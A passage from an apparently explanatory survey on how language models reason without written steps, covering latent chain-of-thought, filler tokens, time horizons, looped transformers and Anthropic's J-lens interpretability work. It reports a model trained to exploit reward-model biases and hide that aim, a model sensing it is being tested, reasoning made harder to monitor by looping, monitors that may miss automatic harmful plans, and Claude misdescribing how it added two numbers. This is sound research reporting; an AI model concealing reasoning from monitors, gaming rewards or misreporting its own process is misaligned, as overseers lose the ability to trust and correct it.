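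In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the chain goes from 3 to 13 and then to 16. The task tests serial steps and can't show whether a model explores several paths at once, because each chain has only one path.

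On such two-step problems, the researchers could read the intermediate result, 13 in this case, at all six vectors with the logit lens. They then changed the second input and restored parts of the internal state from the original run. Restoring the state at the marker just before the vectors, after the second layer, always brought back the right answer. Restoring it at the first vector worked about 80% of the time, at the second about 70%, and at later vectors never. So the intermediate result was still readable at several vectors where it no longer affected the answer. Attention carried the last input straight to the answer position, without passing it through the vectors.

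In three-step problems, both intermediate results appeared in the vectors. In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two did, even when the model was allowed up to 20 vectors.

Liang and Pan think the model can skip early steps because the task often erases their effect. For example, multiplying by 10, adding 1 and taking the remainder after division by 50 turns both 13 and 18 into 31, so later results don't depend on which number came first. This can't happen when the divisor is a prime number such as 41, because different numbers then always give different results. On problems of mixed length, CODI's accuracy was 44.0% with 50 but only 8.7% with 41, where the intermediate results also disappeared from the vectors. Written reasoning scored 100% with both. CODI's vectors therefore seem to work mainly when the model can compress the chain of steps.

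### Why do the results differ?

Part of the disagreement may come from the number of layers. A two-layer network probably can't follow three or four edges during its pass over the question, so it has to use the vectors. A 12-layer network might not need them. The deeper models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch support this. With eight or 12 layers, the final answer often appeared early, and removing the vectors usually reduced accuracy less. But even these models stayed far below 99% without vectors, so depth alone doesn't explain GPT-2's result. Its pretraining and its practice with full written solutions may also have helped.

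The training targets differ too. The two-layer models were trained to predict the next node after each vector. When several next nodes were plausible, spreading probability over them lowered the loss, as it does for a model that predicts a source with hidden states. In the original Coconut, the final stages reward only the answer, so if the model finds it early, keeping alternatives doesn't lower the loss. Latent-SFT trains every vector to match a mixture, but the mixture comes from a single written solution. CODI mainly constrains the state just before the answer, so the model can skip steps.

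The studies also measure different things. Removing every vector shows whether the model depends on the vectors, but not whether it depends on the less likely candidates inside them. In the two-layer models, each node has a known direction, so the theory suggests a more precise test. In the example graph, subtracting C's direction from the first thought should remove E from the second, while D should remain because B also leads to it. If the model recovered E by rereading the question, the first thought would matter less to the search than the theory assumes.

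ProsQA may also be an unusual case. On school mathematics, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with Coconut's vectors and 24.1% with pause tokens, so the model did use the vectors there. Both methods give the model extra positions, but only the vectors carry a result from the last layer back to the first. That would help even if each vector contained only one partial solution.

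## How much can a model work out with no reasoning written down?

Written tokens and continuous thoughts both let a model run an earlier result through its layers again. In a no-CoT test, the model must answer without writing any reasoning, so an ordinary transformer gets only one pass through its layers.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but only polynomially (as n² or n³, for example, but not 2ⁿ). Each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are on, so a few layers can add up or sort a long list of numbers.

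A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several proofs of such limits, and the exact limit depends on each proof's assumptions. Precision matters because a number with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information.

Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row and 1,000 swaps, and asks for the final order. Following the swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A network can instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes 10 rounds. A million swaps would take 20. Theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no fixed number of rounds is enough for any number of swaps, which would put the problem outside TC⁰. Some planning problems are probably harder still. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a network is unlikely to solve them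 even if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

The model can get past this limit by writing down its intermediate steps. If it writes the order of the cups after each swap, each pass only has to handle one swap, and the chain of steps can get longer with every token. With enough written steps, the same transformer can do anything that an ordinary computer program can do in polynomial time.

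None of this shows how many steps a particular model can manage. A model with dozens of layers might have enough for the 20 rounds that a million swaps require. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) makes the same point about a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu. The theorem, which doesn't rely on unproven assumptions, guarantees that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in a row if the prompt is long enough. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the prompt would have to be so long that its token count has more than 10³⁴ digits. Real models fail on far shorter prompts, but only experiments can show at what length.

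### Does accuracy fall as the steps add up?

Kurtulush tested three open models from 2024 (Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B) on five standard benchmarks. In one condition, the models could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason. In the other, they had to answer within 32. The limits were somewhat higher for competition mathematics and coding. A 32-token limit leaves little room for written reasoning, but it still allows 32 forward passes, one for each token. In May 2026, after seeing some of the results for one model, Kurtulush publicly registered four predictions.

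| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning affects accuracy, and without it models fail on problems with many steps | Partly confirmed: it added 54 to 68 points in mathematics but little on tests of knowledge |
| Tasks with more serial depth gain more from written reasoning | Confirmed for the three models together, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B alone |
| On general-knowledge questions, models do at least as well without it | Falsified: it added 2 to 5 points |
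| School mathematics gains the most | A tie with competition mathematics (60.6 and 60.5 points) |

The second result is weaker than it looks. Kurtulush gave each benchmark one of only two depth values, so the correlation mainly compares mathematics and coding with tests of knowledge. The two groups differ in many ways besides depth, and the models may have seen many of the knowledge questions in training.

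Comparing easier and harder problems within one benchmark is more informative. The table shows Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy in percent, with school problems sorted by the number of calculations in their solutions and competition problems by a rougher count of equations.

| Steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, immediate answer | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| School mathematics, written reasoning | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
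| Competition mathematics, immediate answer | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| Competition mathematics, written reasoning | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

We would expect accuracy to fall somewhat as problems require more steps, as with the sums of several facts. On the school problems, however, it stays level up to three steps and then drops sharply, roughly as it would if the model had enough layers for about three steps. If every step succeeded 54% of the time, only about 16% of three-step problems would come out right. Accuracy declines more steadily on the competition problems. The last figure for immediate answers to school problems represents one correct answer out of 14.

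Memorized answers explain little of the gap. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the school mathematics problems, written reasoning still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points. But Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without written reasoning fell from 39.9% on the original problems to 30.4% on the changed ones, so it may have memorized some of the original answers.

On coding, explaining first raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B by 23 points but lowered that of Qwen-2.5-7B by 29, and Kurtulush has no explanation for the difference. The paper's coding figures are also inconsistent. When Qwen-2.5-32B answers immediately, its accuracies at each depth average about 16%, but the paper reports an overall accuracy of 62.2%.

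### More positions but no more layers

Written reasoning gives a model more serial depth but also more computation of every kind, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effects. Filler tokens can help, because they add computation without adding serial depth.

At any position, layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 computed there or at earlier positions. It can't use anything from layer 11, even if layer 11 produced it hundreds of tokens earlier. So if a chain of steps has already used all the layers, a later position can't continue it unless the result is written out as a token, which the first layer can then read. Filler tokens can't carry the result this way because their text is fixed in advance.

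Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculations for Google's Gemma 3 models show that prompt length has little effect on the serial depth of one pass. For the version with 27 billion parameters and a prompt of T tokens, they put the depth at no more than 11,322 + 20·log₂ T. Adding 300 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt raises this upper bound from about 11,455 to 11,495, only because attention has more terms to add up. The filler also gives the model four times as many positions to compute at. The blog post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making a model's layers larger, and written reasoning to adding layers.

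The classic demonstration is *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, a 2024 paper that trained a small transformer to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list could have up to 14 numbers, which makes 364 triplets to check, and the model had only six attention heads. With a row of meaningless dots before the answer, it could spread the triplets over the dots and then pick out one that added up to zero. No triplet depends on the result of another, so checking them all adds width but hardly any depth. However, the training required specially designed examples and position information, and the model learned to use the dots for only this problem.

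Extra width can sometimes replace depth. If the second step depends on the result of the first, a model could do the second step for every possible result at once and keep only the answer that applies. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,000 with ten possible results at each of three steps. A reply to the blog post describes a more practical benefit, which is that a step that would normally take many layers might fit into three if the model can split it across several positions, leaving more layers for the rest of the chain. So filler can help with problems that look serial, as long as the model has enough layers for the shortest possible chain.

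### Which models benefit from filler?

Earlier work found that language models released before 2024 got no benefit from filler they hadn't been trained to use. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer ones on two sets of problems. One consisted of 907 mostly easy competition problems, such as how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). The other consisted of generated arithmetic, such as

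(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means dividing and rounding down. The longest chain in this example has five steps. The model has to multiply, divide, multiply again and subtract twice to reach 2,034, while it can work out 77 − −56 in parallel.

The models saw ten solved examples and had to give the answer immediately. Some prompts repeated the problem or added a count after it, as in Greenblatt's tests on sums. Adding a count to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. The kind of filler made little difference, since rows of dots gave 50% and dummy Latin text gave 51%. The next table shows accuracy in percent on 600 arithmetic problems.

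| Model | Problem alone | Count to 100 | Ten copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

Neither repeats nor counting clearly helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B on the arithmetic. All nine scored below 17% when given the problem alone. Every model that scored 25% or more on the problem alone did better with repeats, but counting didn't clearly help GPT-5.2 and made Gemini 3 Pro do much worse. Greenblatt suspects that models become able to use repeats fairly abruptly once they reach a certain level of ability. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably,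 so models could do this for some time before anyone noticed.

It isn't clear what the models do with the extra positions. Greenblatt points out that the gains might come only from arithmetic, even on word problems. Multiplying two numbers involves several smaller, independent products, so a model could plausibly compute them at different positions and need fewer layers for each multiplication.

Filler helped much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason in up to 12,000 tokens. Written reasoning added about 45 percentage points to its score, compared with about 6 from filler. The gains from filler on two-hop and three-hop questions were similarly limited.

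### Three minutes of human work

Accuracy on a set of problems depends on how hard they are, so researchers have looked for a common scale. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measure how long people need to answer the questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. The method comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools.

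For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its time horizon. Suppose h is 3 minutes and b is 1. The model would then answer 75% of one-minute questions, 25% of nine-minute questions and 10% of 27-minute questions. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can answer everything that takes a person less than three minutes, or nothing that takes longer.

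GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. This interval comes from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled benchmarks, questions and answers, and also allows for errors in the human times. If the trend continues, Ward and colleagues expect a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

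The human times are for people with a calculator, paper and pencil. They are a weak point because the researchers had measured times for only some of the benchmarks and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. The researchers found a roughly similar trend when they used only questions with measured times.

They also used a second scale that doesn't depend on people. OpenAI's o3-mini tried each question eight times with written reasoning, and the question's length was the number of tokens in its shortest successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days. It leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved, but the other models rarely solved those without written reasoning.

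A model that has memorized an answer could appear to have done several minutes of reasoning. When Greenblatt was choosing problems, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of some well-known competition questions and did no worse on the harder ones. A model that was working out the answers should have failed more often as the problems got harder, so Greenblatt discarded those sets. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty increased. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, but say that many require substantial reasoning. They keep their data private so that future models can't train on it.

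They still call their result a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately, and better prompts could improve their performance. Greenblatt estimated that repeating the problem makes the horizon about 1.3 times as long for models that can use repeats. Memorization raises the estimate, however, so three minutes is a lower bound on what the model can answer but not necessarily on how much it can reason.

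The horizon also doesn't distinguish serial depth from parallel work. A person might take three minutes to find the one misspelled name in a list of 200, because people read names one after another. A model can check all 200 names in the same layers, each at its own position. But a chain of dependent steps that also takes a person three minutes might be far beyond the model.

The study's newest model is GPT-5.5, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

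### Running the same layers again

A model can also gain serial depth without writing anything by running a block of its layers more than once. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model that does it a looped transformer. Each time the block repeats, the vector at each position goes from the block's last layer back to its first. If a block of 20 layers runs four times, the vector goes through 80 layers, but the model stores only 20 layers of weights for the block.

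Unlike continuous thoughts, the loops take place within one pass and don't add positions.

Looping could help with two-hop questions where a model finds the bridge entity too late in the pass, because a second loop would run the vector through the needed layers again. The back-patching experiments imitated this by hand.

In full, the approximate formula that Sheffield and colleagues give for the depth of a standard transformer is

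depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text, with the logarithms rounded up. For a looped model, they multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. The table applies these rules to an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens.

| Change to the model or its input | Depth between readable tokens |
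|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Twice as much text | 5,220 |
| Twice the width | 5,400 |
| All layers run twice | 10,320 |
| 100 continuous thoughts in a row | 516,000 |

Doubling the number of separate layers would also give 10,320, but the model would need about twice as many weights. The figure stays at 5,160 however much reasoning the model writes within the same limit on the text, because the measure restarts at every readable token.

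A model with a fixed number of loops is still a transformer of fixed depth, so it remains within TC⁰. That limit disappears only if the number of loops can grow with the problem, as it can in some looped designs. If each loop combined neighbouring swaps in pairs, 10 loops would be enough for 1,000 swaps of the cups, and 20 for a million.

Models can also loop through text. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of tokens and revises it up to 48 times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that if people can read and understand the drafts, the depth between readable tokens is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they can't, the depth is up to about 48 times as great, though the model normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

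### What did OpenAI confirm about Astra?

On September 1, 2026, The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, reported that a new technique had improved Astra but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, according to an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

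OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X the next day that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied in the statement that Astra uses loops. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation of the statement in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's post.

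The closest thing to confirmation is a *Fortune* article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), which reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra loops at least some of its layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on September 3, doesn't mention loops or depth, but it does report that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Six days later, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

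OpenAI has publicly put a limit on Astra's depth, but the evidence for loops comes from press reports, and none of these sources gives the number of loops. Even within that limit, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's models just before it, because those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. They estimate that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

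Depth probably explains only part of the improvement in what models can work out without writing down their reasoning. At one doubling every 373 days, the time horizon would have grown about eightfold between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 is no deeper than Astra, it is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. The rest of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as wider layers, better recall of facts, or training that makes better use of each layer.

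Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about Belgrade's airport could also come from either more depth or better training. A looped model whose number of loops can vary would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could run the same weights with one, two and four loops and see whether the model can answer questions with more hops each time.

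## Can a model think about one thing while writing another?

In a no-CoT test, a model can use the whole pass to work on the question. Hidden work may be harder while the model is writing about something else. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The copy didn't mention fruit, so they had to look for it in the model's vectors.

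### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works badly in early layers, whose vectors are not yet in the final layer's format. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to a vector. The researchers built it as follows:

1. They ran the model on a text and took the vector at one layer and position.
2. They calculated how a tiny change to each number in that vector would change the vectors at the end of the model, at the same position and at all later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
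3. They averaged these tables over many positions and 1,000 texts, which gave one table Jₗ for each layer l.
4. They multiplied Jₗ by W, the table that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. Each row of WJₗ is a direction for one token. Moving a layer-l vector in that direction raises the token's score, on average, at this position or a later one.

To read a vector h, they compute softmax(W · norm(Jₗh)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling, and list the tokens with the highest probabilities. If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, this would be the same as the logit lens.

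A vector can make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging removes these effects and leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model output the word, even if the model never outputs it in the text at hand. On a two-step prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens skipped to "red", which it showed from 38% of the way through the model onward.

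Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors that are sums of a few token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. It is not a separate set of dimensions, because a model has more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so combining token directions can produce almost any vector. The J-space part of the model's vectors never explains more than 10% of their variation. It has readable content only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

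### Oranges, arithmetic and the Golden Gate Bridge

While Claude was copying the "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. In the last few layers, "edly", the next token of the copy, ranked first. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "arithmetic" appeared at the same position, then "nine", then "seven" in later layers.

So the pass that produced "edly" also represented the answer to an unrelated problem. It is less certain that this pass calculated the answer, because Claude had already read the problem in the prompt and attention could have brought the result from there. Nine appeared before seven in the readout, which suggests that at least some of the calculation happened at "ook", but the readout alone isn't enough to confirm this.

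The target also appeared in the J-space on most trials when the prompt merely mentioned the fruit or the arithmetic problem, without an instruction to concentrate on it. It appeared much less often when the prompt described the fruit or problem as irrelevant to the task.

In another test, the researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence. The J-lens showed "bridge" anyway, along with "damn". Across 40 forbidden concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, suggests that Claude seems to notice when its control fails. But the full paper acknowledges that the instruction itself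 could have triggered these words, whether or not the model had failed.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how much of the "spider" direction s and the "ant" direction t each vector contained. If these amounts are a and b, the edited vector is

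h + (b − a)s + (a − b)t.

This swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-hop prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model first uses the animal to find the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction contains some of "8" and that the swap inserts the new answer directly.

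The result also holds when the concept's representation is found without the lens. The researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply it, then split this into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of prompts, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space content fixed.

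Arithmetic gave perhaps the clearest demonstration. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 goes through 21 and 42 to reach 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which step it replaced.

Replacing one country with another changed answers about capitals, languages and other facts in 42 of 48 trials, but similar swaps of number words failed in all 48 at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match the lens's number tokens.

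### Which tasks survive without the J-space?

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the removal would affect hidden reasoning more than the choice of the next word. They then ran Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, counting school mathematics with and without written reasoning as two.

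| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a cipher, summarizing, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller with written reasoning than without | School mathematics |

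Accuracy on the multi-step questions fell almost to zero with the largest range of layers. The mathematics result fits the idea that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally.

The researchers distinguish the automatic processing that survives from the flexible reasoning that doesn't. But all five tasks that survived only required the model to choose from a few options or copy something from the prompt, while the seven that failed required it to produce its own answer. Some of the damage may therefore be to the model's ability to find words rather than to its reasoning. The model also did badly on trivia, although Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space.

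More targeted experiments support the distinction better. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Claude also keeps track of line length when continuing text with regular line breaks, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did so. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. So a model can count while it writes without any sign of the count in the J-space.

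### How many concepts fit?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. According to the theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. If the J-space is similar, it should have limited capacity.

The researchers estimated that capacity by rebuilding each vector from token directions, adding directions until another one helped no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 directions in the relevant layers. However, several directions can belong to one idea, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" might after the word "shark".

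They therefore also gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words it had read were among the lens's top 25. With unrelated words, about six appeared somewhere in the relevant layers, but only one or two in any single layer. With 80 words from one category, nearly all appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read, so it was probably representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items.

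These figures are for a single position. Attention can still retrieve a word that is no longer in the current J-space, so six isn't a limit on how many facts a pass over a whole prompt can use.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on drafts of the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain that the theory also predicts that a stimulus enters the workspace all at once or not at all. They asked for a test of this prediction, and the final paper includes one that is directly relevant to blended inputs.

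The researchers ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the model's vector changed smoothly with the proportions. From 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country's vector or the other's, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Even with the most ambiguous blends, most individual runs ended up near one country's vector. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' findings on blends in Soft Thinking. The main measurement in this experiment didn't rely on a lens. So a model can represent two concepts when the prompt names them separately, but it tends to represent just one of them when they are blended in a single vector.

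### Holding a concept and computing with it

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested asking the model to do two things at once. The final paper reports such a test, in which Claude copied a sentence with two hidden tasks in mind.

When the model was asked to concentrate on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the tasks didn't interfere with each other. At positions where one concept appeared in the J-lens's top ten, the other did too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they were independent. When the model was asked to concentrate on a concept and work out 3² − 2, the two shared a position only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. In one example, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer, seven, at "on". The model writes each of these tokens in a separate pass, so it seems to have mostly alternated between the concept and the arithmetic.

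The arithmetic results dropped more when the two tasks were paired. The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only hidden task, but in 72% when Claude also had to hold a concept in mind.

None of the paper's experiments shows two unrelated hidden computations finishing together. The closest has the model do a calculation while copying a sentence, and copying takes little computation. One could ask Claude to work out both 3² − 2 and neon's atomic number while it copies the sentence, then check whether 7 and 10 appear at the same position. Changing an intermediate result of one calculation should then not change the other answer. Greenblatt's sums of two facts remain better evidence of parallel lookups, though those lookups can happen at different positions in the prompt.

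### Is it really a global workspace?

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, consciousness researcher Erik Hoel argues that most of the findings follow from the method. The J-lens looks for states that influence what the model will say, and such states would naturally also be useful for reasoning. If a theory equates consciousness with information a system can report, no report could contradict it. Hoel also points out that, by the paper's own account, the logit lens captures much of the same structure, and that the researchers set the boundary between the workspace and the output layers partly after seeing the data.

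This objection weakens the comparison with consciousness more than it weakens the evidence about hidden reasoning. The definition of the lens guarantees that adding "ant" makes the model more likely to say "ant", but not that the model will count six legs. The line-length test shows that information can guide the model's writing without entering the J-space, so the J-space doesn't contain everything that affects the output.

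Hoel also objects that the workspace may not exist in other models. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three distinct blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Someone outside Anthropic ran the company's code on open models and found no such clear division, though Hoel cautions that this wasn't an exact replication. AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* notes that Anthropic invited Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to replicate some of the findings on an open model, and that he got a more positive result.

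In the invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning. They are less convinced that these representations form a single system, since separate mechanisms could make different representations available for these uses. The theory also describes specialized modules that all receive the workspace's contents, and the paper doesn't identify any in Claude.

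Anthropic claims only that the J-space supports the functions of access consciousness, which means having information available for report, reasoning and control of action. It says the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on language models' internals, but they remain very uncertain whether such models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache expect the separate puzzle of experience to disappear once researchers understand how the brain processes conscious information. They still urge caution in comparing Claude with people, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

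### How far can one trust these readings?

The J-lens lists single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. It also doesn't show how concepts fit together, such as which of two numbers answers which question. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists.

The lens has passed some tests in which the researchers knew what to look for. One test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system scoring its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 tokens, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" The words never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

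Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce sentences instead of lists. One network describes a vector in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve information about the vector. But as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the second network can learn to use false statements, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description.

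Anthropic's researchers checked whether NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested. They pushed the model's vectors toward "test" or "ordinary conversation", rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and compared tests with real use. For the J-lens paper, they repeated these checks with a score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". Pushing the vectors changed the score in the expected direction on all six sets of tests. More realistic prompts lowered the score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

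The two tools also largely agreed. In about 85% of comparisons between a position where the NLA had found signs of suspicion and one where it hadn't, the J-lens score was higher at the first. Agreement between the tools is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because the same feature of a vector could mislead both.

In another comparison, an AI investigator used the tools to judge 18 claims about a model's hidden reasoning in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts and worse on two. The comparison favours the NLA because the answers counted as correct came from the original NLA study, and Nanda was not confident that they were right.

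In a forum post, Viswanath addressed this doubt by inserting known concepts into a model's vectors. The NLA identified them, with no false positives across four kinds of control. Inserted concepts may be easier to identify than those a model produces while working, and Viswanath suggests testing natural cases next.

Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens takes little enough compute to screen large numbers of transcripts and flag some for review. But they don't claim that it would catch every harmful plan. If training has made a harmful behaviour automatic, the model might carry it out without using the J-space, much as it tracks line length.

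## What does parallel computation mean for trust in written reasoning?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers' graph of the model's features shows the model using a different one.

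Two paths ran through the layers in parallel. The first estimated the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The second used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carried a 1. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer 95 in the conversation that contained the explanation.

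The model also uses the last-digit path outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the publication year, 1995, partly by using the same feature for adding a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This fits with the last digit having a separate path, since only that digit changed.

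### Why the explanation was wrong

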